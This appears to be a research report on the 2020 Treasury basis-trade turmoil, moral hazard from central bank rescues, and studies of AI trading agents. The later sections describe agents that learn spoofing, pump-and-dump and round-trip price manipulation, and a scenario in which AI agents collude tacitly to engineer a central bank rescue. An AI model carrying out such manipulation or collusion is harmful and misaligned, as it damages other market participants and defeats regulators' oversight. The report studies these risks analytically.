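Pension funds and other asset managers often buy Treasury futures because these need little cash up front. Their demand can lift the futures price slightly above the cost of buying a Treasury and financing it until the contract's delivery date. A hedge fund can earn the difference by buying the Treasury, selling the future and holding both until delivery. It pays for the Treasury mostly with repo, a short-term loan secured by the Treasury. Barth and Kahn (2020), in *Basis Trades and Treasury Market Illiquidity*, give the profit as

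F − P(1 + r)ᵀ,

where P is the Treasury's price today, F is the futures price, r is the repo rate and T is the time until delivery.

Suppose a fund buys $1 billion of Treasuries and sells futures that will bring in $1,003 million in three months. Its lender applies a 2% "haircut", so it lends the fund $980 million against the Treasuries. At 1% a year, three months' interest comes to $2.45 million. The fund also deposits $3 million with the futures exchange as margin. It makes $550,000 on $23 million of its own money, or almost 10% a year. Without borrowing, it would have made about 1.2% a year.

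The typical 2% haircut on Treasuries allowed leverage of up to 50 to 1. Schrimpf, Shin and Sushko (2020), of the Bank for International Settlements, give the example of an investor who can borrow $99 against $100 of Treasuries, which allows leverage of 100 to 1.

The two prices must meet on the delivery date, so a fund that can hold its position until then is almost certain to profit. Until then, it must cover any losses on its futures in cash each day. If the futures rise by 1.5% and the Treasuries by only 1%, the fund owes the exchange about $15 million, while its Treasuries have gained $10 million. It can borrow $9.8 million against that gain but must find the other $5.2 million from its own cash. If the exchange also raises its margin requirement by 30%, the fund needs another $900,000. A rise in the haircut from 2% to 3% would require a further $10.1 million.

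A fund that cannot pay a margin call has to sell its Treasuries and buy back its futures. Both trades widen the gap between Treasury and futures prices, which causes losses and margin calls at every other fund with the same position.

### The dash for cash

Investors usually buy Treasuries when stocks fall, which raises prices and lowers yields. They did so in late February 2020, as the pandemic spread. But between March 9 and 18, the ten-year Treasury yield rose by 0.64 percentage points while stocks kept falling. That rise cut the price of a ten-year bond by roughly 6%. *The Treasury market in spring 2020* (Vissing-Jorgensen, 2021) found that investors needed cash urgently and Treasuries were what they could sell. They had not lost confidence in the US government's ability to pay.

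Foreign investors reduced their Treasury holdings by about $257 billion in March, according to Barth and Kahn. Central banks and other official holders accounted for $147 billion of that, and some of them needed dollars to support their own currencies. *Liberty Street Economics*, the New York Fed's blog, estimated in 2022 that dollar assets made up more than 80% of the reserves central banks sold but only about 60% of the reserves they held.

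Mutual funds sold Treasuries to meet investors' withdrawals, which reached $265 billion from bond funds in March, according to Vissing-Jorgensen's *Bond markets in Spring 2020 and the response of the Federal Reserve* (2020), an early slide version of her study. The funds sold Treasuries first because corporate bonds were harder to sell. Hedge funds faced higher margin requirements. Between February 28 and March 16, the futures exchange raised margins by more than 30% for Treasury notes, which mature in ten years or less, and more than doubled them for longer bonds.

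Dealers, the banks and brokers that trade Treasuries with investors, already held unusually large amounts when the selling began. They could not find enough buyers and became reluctant to quote prices for older Treasuries, which trade less often than new ones. Rules on bank leverage may also have discouraged them from buying more. Fast trading firms, which supply much of the liquidity in newly issued Treasuries, also pulled back, and their positions were too small to have absorbed a week of selling. The Financial Stability Board's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020) described liquidity from some newer electronic traders as potentially less robust. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, concluded that heavy selling and dealers' limited capacity had reinforced each other.

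By March 17, a new basis trade offered a return about two percentage points a year above the yield on Treasury bills. With leverage of 50 to 1, the trade would have made a very large profit for anyone with spare cash who was willing to risk waiting, but few took it.

On Sunday, March 15, the Fed announced that it would buy $500 billion of Treasuries and $200 billion of mortgage bonds. Treasury yields still rose on the 17th and 18th. They began to fall only when the Fed sharply increased its daily purchases on the 19th. The Fed removed the limit on its purchases on the 23rd, and it had bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries by the end of the month. Vissing-Jorgensen concludes that the purchases, more than the announcement, brought yields down. Corporate bond yields, by contrast, fell sharply when the Fed announced on March 23 that it would buy corporate bonds, seven weeks before it bought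 any.

A trader who trusted the announcement and bought Treasuries with borrowed money on March 16, hoping to profit from the rescue, could have received a margin call before the rescue took effect.

### How much hedge funds sold

Schrimpf and colleagues blamed hedge funds unwinding the basis trade for much of the selling that overwhelmed dealers. Other researchers doubted this, partly because hedge funds' sales were hard to measure. *LTCM Redux?* (Kruttli, Monin and colleagues, 2024) used confidential filings from the funds, Vissing-Jorgensen used national accounts that group US hedge funds with households, and Barth and Kahn used the funds' futures positions. This report takes the Financial Stability Board's estimate from ForexLive's *The financial system remains too fragile*, which reported on the Board's review.

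| | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Barth and Kahn | Fall in hedge funds' short futures positions, February 18 to March 17 | $90 billion, from $774 billion to $684 billion |
| Vissing-Jorgensen | Fall in the same positions, first quarter | $127 billion |
| Vissing-Jorgensen | Treasuries sold by households and US hedge funds, first quarter | $249 billion |
| Financial Stability Board | Treasuries sold to unwind the basis trade at the height of the panic | $90 billion |
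| Kruttli and colleagues | Average fund's cut in its Treasury positions, March | About 25%, both long and short |

Before the crisis, the funds in Kruttli and colleagues' data had long Treasury positions of about $1.4 trillion and short positions of $0.9 trillion. Taking 25% of the long positions, or $350 billion, is a poor estimate of what the funds sold, because the 25% cut is for the average fund, not the total, and the positions include futures. *Hedge Fund Treasury Trading and Funding Fragility* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, put the average cut at close to 20%.

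Foreign investors probably sold more than hedge funds did, but the two groups overlap. Vissing-Jorgensen's slides show that the largest foreign seller was the Cayman Islands, where many hedge funds are registered. The Investment Company Institute, which represents US mutual funds and so has an obvious interest in the comparison, stresses that foreigners sold $311 billion of Treasury notes and bonds in March, three times what it estimates bond mutual funds sold.

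Di Maggio, who also worked on the study of fire sales and brokers, estimated that hedge funds accounted for only 4% to 9% of trading in Treasuries, according to Institutional Investor's *A Harvard Researcher Found Hedge Funds Weren't to Blame*. But trading volume is a weak measure of selling pressure. In the flash crash, for example, fast traders added to volume by passing the same contracts back and forth. A group with 5% of the volume could account for a much larger share of the net selling.

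Barth and Kahn also tested whether the funds' selling had done much damage. Basis traders concentrate on whichever Treasury is cheapest to deliver under each futures contract. If their sales had overwhelmed dealers, these Treasuries should have become cheap compared with similar ones that cannot be delivered, but they became more expensive. Vissing-Jorgensen adds that the funds had mostly traded two-year Treasuries, while the worst disruption was in longer maturities. In a later paper, *Hedge Funds and the Treasury Cash-Futures Disconnect* (2021), Barth and Kahn concluded that the unwinding was probably a consequence of the stress and not its main cause. The Fed also judged that the evidence for hedge funds as the primary driver "remains weak" (quoted in Tooze 2020).

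These findings make it unlikely that the basis trade started the crisis. They are weaker evidence that the trade could not have made it worse, because the Fed stepped in before most funds ran out of options. Barth and Kahn themselves say that the intervention may have prevented this.

### Did anyone gain from making it worse?

Kruttli and colleagues found that hedge funds trading Treasuries lost about 10% on average in March 2020. The funds sold mainly because of their own risk limits rather than a loss of financing. Repo lending to them held steady, haircuts did not rise, and investors withdrew less than 2% of their money that quarter.

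A common risk limit uses value-at-risk, here the loss that a fund expects to exceed in only one month in twenty. It averaged 4.7% of the funds' capital, less than half their March losses. Funds that entered the crisis near or above their usual limit sold more. Among large arbitrage funds, a risk-bearing capacity one standard deviation lower was associated with a 12% larger sell-off. The funds also ended March with 20% more cash, probably in case investors later withdrew money.

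The heaviest sellers had worse returns afterwards. If they had sold to buy back at lower prices, or because they expected the Fed to restore prices, they should have done better. Risk limits explain the selling without assuming any incentive to destabilize the market.

A trader with the opposite position could have gained from a deeper crisis. Someone who had sold $1 billion of Treasuries short and bought futures would have made $5 million each time the gap between the two prices widened by half a percentage point. Selling more Treasuries would have widened the gap further and set off margin calls at the basis funds. Other traders knew that the funds were in trouble. The Financial Times' *US Treasuries* (2020) reported that rumours of collapsing hedge funds were spreading through the industry's WhatsApp groups. But none of these studies identified a trader who exploited this. Kruttli and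 colleagues used monthly data on positions, which would miss a trader who entered on March 9 and left on March 18.

Some hedge funds instead bought what others had to sell. *Liquidity Provision in a One-Sided Market* (Kruttli, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024) found that hedge funds increased their holdings of corporate bonds during the crisis.

### How an expected rescue changes the payoff

The fund with $23 million in the basis trade makes $2.2 million in a calm year. Suppose that each year brings a 10% chance of a crisis, in which the fund loses all $23 million if nobody intervenes but only $4 million if the central bank does. If ρ is the probability that the central bank intervenes in a crisis, the fund's expected profit, in millions of dollars a year, is

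0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × [4ρ + 23(1 − ρ)] = 1.9ρ − 0.32.

On average, the fund loses $320,000 a year if there is no chance of a rescue and makes $1.58 million if a rescue is certain. The trade becomes profitable on average once the chance of a rescue passes about 17%, and the fund then has a reason to do as much of it as it can finance. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that protection against a loss encourages people to take the risk.

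A fund of this size could fail without the central bank noticing. But if a thousand funds hold the same position, a crisis could force $1 trillion of sales, and the central bank would almost have to intervene. Each fund that joins makes a rescue slightly more likely for the others. A trade that would lose money for a single fund can therefore be profitable when many funds make it, even if none of them wants a crisis.

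A larger trader might have a reason to make a rescue more likely. Suppose it has lost $60 million in a strained market and would recover $50 million if the central bank stepped in, which it thinks is 30% likely. By selling heavily for an afternoon, at a cost of $5 million, it can make conditions look bad enough to raise that chance to 50%. This raises its expected recovery by $10 million, which is $5 million more than the selling costs.

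This trader would have preferred a calm market, so at least over the whole episode, it doesn't satisfy the premise that an agent earns more in an unstable market than in a calm one. But once the strain has begun, the trader gains by making it worse. A test that checked only whether an agent profits from crises overall would miss this incentive.

Rescues also discourage some destabilizing trades. The market makers who bought ahead of Long-Term Capital Management lost money after its rescue, and anyone still betting against Treasuries on March 19, 2020 was doing so while the Fed was buying them. An expected rescue therefore makes it less attractive to bet on a deeper fall and more attractive to hold the assets the central bank will support. An agent's positions determine which effect matters more.

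### The trade since 2020

The Financial Stability Board warned in its review that the intervention could encourage market participants to neglect their own liquidity risks. The basis trade shrank at first, and hedge funds' short futures positions had fallen to $554 billion by the end of April 2020. But by October 2023, hedge funds were "piling in once again", according to Axios' *A Wall Street trade that roiled COVID-era markets is back* (2023).

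*How Hedge Funds Really Trade the $30 Trillion Treasury Market* (Bawa, 2025) reports that hedge funds registered in the Cayman Islands held $1.85 trillion of Treasuries by late 2025, about $1 trillion more than in 2022. The largest funds had leverage above 18 to 1. The $1.85 trillion includes Treasuries held for reasons other than the basis trade. Fed Governor Lisa Cook warned in November 2025 that such trades could make the market more vulnerable to stress.

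The growth is consistent with funds counting on another rescue, but it is weak evidence that they are, because the trade also grew rapidly between 2018 and 2019, before the Fed rescued it. Barth and Kahn suggest other reasons for that earlier growth, including weaker foreign demand for Treasuries and leverage rules that pushed the trade from banks to hedge funds.

In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most imports, the ten-year yield rose from about 4% to 4.5% in roughly a week. Many commentators blamed the basis trade. Funds unwinding it would have bought back their futures, which should have reduced the number of outstanding contracts. The blog post *What didn't happen in the bond market* found neither this drop nor the other signs of an unwind that it looked for. The Fed made no emergency purchases, but Trump paused most of the tariffs on April 9 and said he had been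 watching the bond market, so pressure on a market can also bring relief from politicians.

Firms must put many Treasury purchases and sales through a clearing house by the end of 2026, and many repo loans by the middle of 2027, under a timetable the Securities and Exchange Commission set in February 2025. The clearing house collects margin, which should make very small haircuts harder to obtain. US regulators have also loosened a leverage limit on the largest banks, effective April 2026. This gives dealers more room to hold Treasuries in a crisis, but also to lend to hedge funds in calm times.

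A proposal published by the Brookings Institution would have the Fed take over the basis trade in a crisis by buying Treasuries and selling futures. Its designers want to support the market without creating moral hazard, according to The DESK's *Central Banks should backstop hedge funds arbitraging the basis trade*. In the example above, such a promise would raise ρ. The promise would avoid encouraging the trade only if the Fed paid so little that the funds still took a painful loss.

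### Could AI traders engineer a rescue?

Markus Brunnermeier, who developed the model of predatory trading with Pedersen, took up this question at the August 2026 Jackson Hole symposium, an annual meeting of central bankers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) starts from what he calls asymmetric understanding, where one side can predict the other's response but not vice versa. An AI agent can learn from a central bank's speeches, minutes and past decisions, but the bank's staff may be unable to translate the agent's decision rule into terms they understand.

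Brunnermeier combines this with the old problem that a central bank cannot credibly promise to let a market collapse. In a crisis, it must decide whether to intervene before it can tell whether a firm is insolvent or only short of cash. He writes that market participants "do not merely anticipate interventions; they can engineer them". Agents that understand these limits could arrange their positions so that the central bank is likely to provide support, even to an insolvent firm.

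He imagines a trap that the central bank recognizes only afterwards. He compares this to a 2016 match of the board game Go, in which expert commentators thought the 37th move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo was a mistake and understood its purpose only later. A central bank might be equally puzzled by an agent's trades until it had to provide support. Agents that colluded tacitly could set such a trap together.

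Brunnermeier presents this as a speculative, adverse scenario and does not estimate how likely it is. He thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. The incentive is plausible because it requires only the arithmetic of the previous example and a reward that ignores the public cost of the rescue. It is more doubtful whether an agent could discover and carry out the strategy.

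An agent would learn even less about rescues than about crises from live trading, because large rescues are rarer. A simulator would help only if the developer included a central bank that responds to the market, and the agent might then learn to exploit the simulated bank's habits instead of the real one's. An LLM agent could use central banks' public explanations of their interventions. Vissing-Jorgensen's slides give the time of day for many of the Fed's announcements that spring.

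Size is another obstacle, because the sales that led the Fed to intervene in March 2020 ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, more than any one fund could produce. Forcing a rescue in that market would need many agents acting together, or one agent that waited for a crisis and then added enough selling to trigger intervention. Smaller markets are more exposed. In 2022 the Bank of England bought about £19 billion of UK government bonds to stop forced selling linked to pension funds.

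Brunnermeier suggests that central banks adopt simpler, stricter rules and become less predictable. He argues that only genuine randomness would remain robust, because an agent could work out any pattern hidden behind a vague policy. Even under a random policy, the trader who sells for an afternoon needs to know only that selling raises the chance of a rescue from 30% to 50%. A lottery would remove this incentive only if worse conditions did not improve the odds of a rescue, and few central banks could ignore worse conditions.

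### Rajan's reply

Raghuram Rajan, a University of Chicago economist and former governor of India's central bank, responded at the symposium with his *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*. He asks whether humans are any less prone than AI to misaligned goals and decisions that nobody can explain. He also doubts that the contest will be between humans and AI, since central banks and traders will both have AI to help them.

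Finance already has ways to deal with people nobody fully understands or trusts. Rajan lists capital, collateral and margins, supervision, making traders share in losses, and limits on scale and leverage. A lender doesn't have to understand a fund's strategy if the fund has enough of its own money at stake. With a haircut of 10% instead of 2%, the fund in the basis trade would need $103 million of its own money for the same $1 billion position, and its return would fall from almost 10% a year to about 3%.

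This is a good answer to the claim that AI makes existing safeguards useless, but a weaker one to the problem of rescues, because the safeguards on hedge funds were limited in 2020. Barth and Kahn note that banks had to hold capital of at least 5% of their assets, while only the haircut limited a hedge fund's leverage. Margins also protect the market best if they are high before a crisis, but the futures exchange raised them during the crisis, when cash was already scarce.

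Rajan asks whether the greater danger is that AI agents will all behave alike, as portfolio insurance programs did in the 1987 crash. To see how similar current models are, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly, and got three different poems. He takes the differences between models as a reason to expect less coordination. But the poems are weak evidence of how the models would trade, because agents that write differently could still all sell when volatility rises, particularly if their owners give them the same risk limits.

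He also raises the possibility that AI could stay calm when humans panic, and supply liquidity. March 2020 gives this some support, since a patient buyer could have earned an unusually high return. But Kruttli and colleagues found that funds with looser risk limits supplied more liquidity and funds near their limits supplied less, which suggests that panic was not the main reason liquidity was short. An AI agent under a tight limit would also have had to sell, even if it stayed calm.

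## Experiments in which a single agent learns to move its market

Hall and Brunnermeier described what a trading agent might learn, but neither trained one. Other researchers have, usually with a single learner in a small simulated market. Their experiments test the premise that an agent will learn from training or experience that it can profit by moving the market.

### How the training method can reveal an incentive

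A news app judged by how well it predicts what readers will click can score higher by predicting better, but also by changing its readers, for example by driving away people with unusual tastes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named this kind of change "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. A trading agent that observes prices and also moves them causes such a shift.

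In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the agent's score. It is revealed if an agent with enough capacity and experience would learn that behaviour, and hidden otherwise. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same.

They showed this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next.

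| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent averages 0 points a round if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. In any single round, though, defecting scores half a point more than cooperating. Krueger and colleagues set γ, the weight on later rewards, to zero, so only the current round should have mattered. With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected.

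The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The agents now often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Agents that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores at replacement, so their copies spread. Setting γ to zero made each agent's own learning short-sighted but did not affect the selection among agents.

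Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time without selection in three of five runs, again with γ at zero. When an agent usually cooperates, cooperation mostly earns 0 because the agent also cooperated the round before, while an agent that usually defects mostly earns −0.5 from defection. Its estimates for the two actions can therefore end up almost equal.

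Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. With population-based training, the service's predictions became accurate sooner, and its readership and the readers' interests changed faster. This extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, so a test on a weak model could miss an incentive that a stronger one would act on.

A trading firm could make the same mistake. Suppose it rewards each agent only for the next minute's profit, so that no agent learns to take a loss now for a gain in a later crash. If the firm also runs many versions of the agent and keeps those with the best monthly results, it partly undoes this precaution. The danger is greatest when each version trades in its own simulation. In a single live market, a version that loses money pushing the price down gains no advantage over the others, because they all share the resulting opportunity.

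Krueger and colleagues tried to use this sharing as a remedy. They moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited the next. In the prisoner's dilemma, this mostly brought cooperation back down to its level under ordinary training, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

### Spoofing as a ready-made action

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), an early experiment on market manipulation, left the agent little to discover. It models a trader who wants to hold as many of two futures contracts as possible while prices are rising. Each square on a small grid represents a combination of holdings, and one square is blocked because nobody is willing to trade. An honest order moves the trader by one square, and a spoofing order costs the same but also moves the blocked square.

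From one square, spoofing reached the goal in two moves, while honest trading took four. Spoofing was among the best actions in most squares. When the researchers raised the cost of every manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, as a fine might, only honest actions remained among the best. Making spoofing unreliable worked less well. Spoofing was still sometimes the best action when it succeeded only one time in ten.

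Martínez-Miranda and colleagues put spoofing on the list of moves and specified what it would do. They found the best actions by value iteration, which calculates them from the complete rules of the game without trial and error. They acknowledge that manipulation might not be optimal on a different grid. Their result shows that a profit-maximizing trader would use a manipulative tool if it were cheap enough, but not whether an agent would come up with the tool itself.

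### A pump and dump found by trial and selection

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) used a genetic algorithm to train an agent that was given no strategies. The agent traded in a simulated market with 900 simple traders, and at each of 800 moments it could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The algorithm started with 10,000 random lists of 800 choices and tested each one in the market. It kept the 400 most profitable lists, made new ones by combining and randomly altering them, and repeated the process for 1,500 generations.

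After 15 million simulated runs, the best list began with heavy buying, which raised the price. Trend-following traders then pushed the price higher while the agent bought little, and the agent sold its shares at the top. Nobody had programmed this strategy, which is known as a "pump and dump".

Mizuta also ran the algorithm in a version of the market where the agent's orders had no effect on prices, as when a developer tests a strategy on recorded prices. In that version, following the best list simply meant buying shares while they were priced below their underlying value. The algorithm and the other traders were the same in both versions, so the manipulation must have come from the agent's effect on prices. This is the clearest support in these early experiments for the premise that an agent can learn from experience to profit by moving prices.

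Mizuta ran the whole procedure only once, on a market that repeated the same random events each time it was simulated. A fixed list of 800 orders can be fitted to those events and would be useless in any other market. The simulated traders were also easy to influence, because they tended to keep a price rise going once it had started. The maximum weight they could give to recent price changes was 100 times the maximum they gave to underlying value.

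### Spoofing assembled from ordinary orders

An agent can also learn to manipulate an order book when none of its available actions is defined as spoofing. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023 draft) studies an algorithm that trades for a market maker. It can post a small or a large offer to buy or sell, trade immediately at the best available price, or do nothing. Posting a large offer to buy and then an offer to sell amounts to spoofing. The large offer makes demand look strong, so other traders hurry to buy and the market maker's sale is more likely to go through.

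Nasdaq data from April 2023 show why this could be profitable. A new offer to sell Apple shares at the best price had a 19% chance of being filled within a second when offers to buy heavily outweighed offers to sell, and a 10% chance when offers to sell heavily outweighed offers to buy.

The algorithm's reward at each step is the change in the market maker's wealth minus αq², where q is the number of shares it holds and α sets the penalty for holding them. Cartea and colleagues proved that spoofing is part of the best strategy for some values of α if the chances of a fill meet certain conditions. The main condition is that a sell order is more likely to be filled than a buy order when buy orders dominate the book, and less likely when sell orders do. All the stocks they examined met the conditions. Spoofing becomes more common as α falls, because a large order may be filled by accident and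 a lower α reduces the penalty for holding the unwanted shares. It becomes less common as the spread narrows.

The proof covers any algorithm that finds the best strategy, so it is more general than a single simulation, but it doesn't show that an algorithm trained on a real exchange would find that strategy. The main version of the model assumes that a large offer always tilts the order book, and other traders keep reacting as they did in April 2023 however often the agent misleads them. Spoofing changes only the agent's chances of trading. The share price in the model moves at random whatever the agent does, so even constant spoofing would not make the market less stable.

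### A round trip that pays

The most detailed experiment on learned price manipulation is by Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*. Their market has no trend followers to lead and no order book to tilt. The agent can profit only from the way its orders move the price, which follows the rule

S_t = S_{t−1} + θ·sign(v_t)·|v_t|^δ + σξ_t.

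Here v_t is the quantity the agent buys at step t (negative when it sells), and θ sets the size of the permanent impact. The last term is random movement, where σ is the volatility and ξ_t is a random number that averages zero. The agent trades at the price S_{t−1} + κv_t, where κ sets the size of the temporary impact.

The exponent δ lies between 0 and 1, so permanent impact is concave, meaning that larger orders move the price more, but less than proportionally. Tsaknaki and colleagues set δ to 0.1, so an order four times as large moves the price only 15% more. The agent must make a round trip, starting and ending with no holdings, so on average it cannot profit from owning an asset that happens to rise in price.

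A five-step trip shows how the agent can make money. It buys x units in each of the first four steps and sells all 4x in the fifth. Each purchase raises the price by θx^δ. The agent sells after four such rises, having bought after none, one, two and three of them, or 1.5 on average. It gains 2.5 rises on each of 4x units, which comes to 10θx^(1+δ). Temporary impact costs κx² on each purchase and κ(4x)² on the sale, or 20κx² in all. The expected profit is

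10θx^(1+δ) − 20κx².

With the researchers' values of θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003, the result depends on the size of the trade:

| x | Gain from permanent impact | Cost of temporary impact | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000079 | 0.000060 | 0.000019 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.006 | −0.005 |

Multiplying x by 10 multiplies the gain by less than 13 but the cost by 100. The round trip breaks even at x ≈ 0.14 and is most profitable at x ≈ 0.07. If impact were linear (δ = 1), the profit would be (10θ − 20κ)x², which is a loss at every trade size. An agent in this market therefore has to learn to buy gradually, sell quickly and keep its trades small.

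### The learner and its model-based rival

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a form of reinforcement learning for actions that can take any value in a range. One neural network, the actor, sets how much to trade. Another, the critic, estimates the reward that will follow, and training adjusts the actor towards trades with higher estimates. Random noise added to the actor's output makes the agent try different trades, and the noise shrinks as training goes on.

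The agent observed only the time, the price and its own holdings, and could trade up to 15 units a step. It trained on 500 round trips of 21 steps each. The researchers assume that a large order lasts 0.39 of a trading day, so 500 trips of that length would take about 195 trading days. By the end of training, the agent was buying steadily for 20 steps and selling everything on the last step.

The researchers compared it with a statistical method that started with the correct formula for price impact but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders carried out in equal pieces. The method then used these estimates to calculate the most profitable trip. The researchers also included two methods that were given the true values. One bought at a constant rate and then sold at a constant rate, and the other searched numerically for the best trip of any shape.

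### Results at three levels of volatility

They tested each method on 1,000 new trips at each level of volatility and repeated the statistical method 100 times with fresh estimates. The table gives average profit per trip in units of 0.0001. An asterisk marks a profit that chance would produce less than one time in twenty. This test applies only to the methods they did not repeat.

| Method | High volatility (σ = 0.0168) | Middle (σ = 0.003) | Low (σ = 0.002) |
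|---|---|---|---|
| Two trading speeds, true values | 32 | 14 | 13* |
| Numerical search, true values | 48 | 25 | 23* |
| Estimates from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Estimates from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| DDPG agent, 500 trips | 11 | 5* | 5* |

Only the agent made a clear profit at middle volatility. The statistical method roughly broke even with 5,000 orders, and its result differed significantly from zero in only 5% of repetitions, about what chance would produce. At low volatility, the statistical method could estimate the market's parameters well enough to earn more than the agent, but only with ten times as much data. With 500 orders it lost money at every volatility level, probably because it sometimes underestimated the cost of trading and traded far too much.

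No method earned a reliable profit at high volatility. This result is the most relevant to real markets, because the researchers based the high volatility level on Microsoft's share price in April 2018 and chose the impact parameters to match a sample of real orders. The other two levels are less than a fifth as volatile.

Volatility doesn't change the expected profit of a given trip in this model, but it makes the profit harder to detect. If the agent's true average profit per trip at high volatility was about 0.0005, as it seems to have been at the other levels, distinguishing it from zero would take roughly 30,000 trips, or more than 40 years of trading at 0.39 of a day per trip.

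The comparison favours the agent in one respect, because it could try out manipulative trades during training and observe the results, whereas the statistical method had data only on orders split into equal pieces.

The reward makes it hard to judge whether the agent discovered the strategy. The paper's formula, S_t v_t − κv_t², counts the value of a purchase as a gain even though buying costs money. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that this favours buying at each step, and that the agent sells first if they reverse the sign of the first term. Both orders can be profitable, because selling first and buying back earns the same on average as buying first and then selling. But the agent has to close its position at the end, so a reward that favours buying already explains much of the pattern of steady purchases and a final sale.

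The size of the trades is better evidence that the agent learned something about the market. If it bought the same amount at each step, the spread of its results implies that this amount was about 0.05 units, not far from the most profitable size of 0.07 and far below the 15 it was allowed. Training the same agent in a market with linear impact, where no round trip is profitable, would help show whether the profit from manipulation had guided it, but the paper reports no such run.

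### From simulated to real markets

Tsaknaki and colleagues built a market that a round trip could exploit, to test whether a learner would find the opportunity. Such opportunities are probably much smaller in real markets. With δ at 0.1, buying a hundredth of a unit moves the price 63% as much as buying a whole unit, so an agent can push the price with almost no money. Raising δ to 0.5, closer to the square-root pattern in real markets, cuts the best profit from the five-step trip to about a fiftieth of its size if θ and κ stay the same. The model also leaves out the spread and fees, either of which could eliminate a profit this small.

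The other traders in these simulations never adapt. On a real exchange, some would notice that steady buying always ended in a large sale, and would sell just before it. The agent would then have to find a new pattern or stop.

The market that Tsaknaki and colleagues simulated has no crises. Random shocks have the same average size at every step, liquidity never dries up and nobody gets a margin call, so an agent cannot learn what its orders would do in a panic. Real data would not help much, because if a crisis occurs on 1% of days, 195 days of trading contain about two crisis days. A developer could add crises to the simulator but would have to guess how they start and how much an extra sale worsens them.

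Manipulating a price is also different from deepening a crisis. Twenty purchases of the size the agent chose raise the price by about 0.0015. Random movement over the same 20 steps is typically about 0.013 at middle volatility, so other traders would hardly notice the agent's effect. The agent in Mizuta's experiment came closer to causing instability, because prices swung more widely with it than without it, but no one was forced to sell and the market did not stop functioning. These experiments support the premise for price manipulation in simulated markets, but they support it for crises only by analogy.

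### Learning to trade against a large order

The analogy would be closer if an agent learned to prey on a forced seller. A non-exhaustive search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which an agent did so.

The nearest experiment is in *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025). They trained a market maker in a simulated order book alongside a program that had to complete a large order in small, equal pieces. They gave the market maker the program's status (buying, selling or absent), so it could anticipate the program's trades, much as the predator can in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model.

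The agent learned to profit from the large purchases. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures average profit relative to how much profit varies, rose from about 40 before the program started buying to 150 while it was buying. When the program was selling, the ratio fell from 38 to −5. The agent tended to hold shares in both cases, so it gained when the price rose and lost when the price fell.

The program got better prices when the agent was in the market. Its purchases cost 0.07% more than the starting price when it traded alone and 0.002% more with the agent present. The extra cost of its sales fell from 0.10% to 0.02%. Jafree and colleagues suggest that the agent may have earned its profit by supplying liquidity, as some traders did for the oil fund that announced its trades.

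This is weak evidence that learning agents would help a seller in distress. The agent could only post or cancel offers at the best prices, so it could not sell aggressively ahead of the program. The program had a fixed amount to trade, and a fall in the price could not force it to sell more.

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) mainly studies two agents learning together, but in one test a single agent was trained against a seller with a fixed timetable. The agent cut its own trading costs in all ten runs, so it learned to take advantage of a predictable seller. However, it had to sell 100 shares of its own, whereas a predator can choose whether to trade.

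A proper test would need a leveraged fund that must sell if the price falls below some level, and an agent free to sell first and buy back later. During training, the agent would have to try sales large enough to trigger the fund's selling, because smaller sales would earn nothing.

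## Markets with many learning traders: tacit collusion and crashes

A learning trader that finds a forced seller will usually have rivals. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, competition between predatory traders shrinks their gains, and an agreement to wait restores them. How much learning agents profit from a crisis therefore depends on whether they compete or hold back together. The main experiments on this question have no forced seller and instead use agents that trade on private information.

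### Why two informed traders would hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) puts learning algorithms into an extended version of a standard market model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each period, two informed traders know what an asset will be worth at the end of the period. They place orders alongside a noise trader, whose orders are random. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price. "Information-insensitive" investors also trade, buying more when the price is below the asset's average value, and do not try to work out what the informed traders know.

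When either informed trader buys, both pay a higher price. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than average this period, and every 100 shares bought raises the price by $1.

| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | 400 | $8.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Both act as a cartel | 300 | 300 | $6.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| A breaks ranks | 450 | 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

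When both buy 400 shares, neither can gain by changing its order alone. A cartel would earn 12.5% more, but each member could then make another $225 by buying 450 shares, at a cost of $450 to the other. Dou and colleagues place the learners' profit π on a scale between these benchmarks:

Δ = (π − π_competition) / (π_cartel − π_competition).

A profit of $1,700 each would score 0.5.

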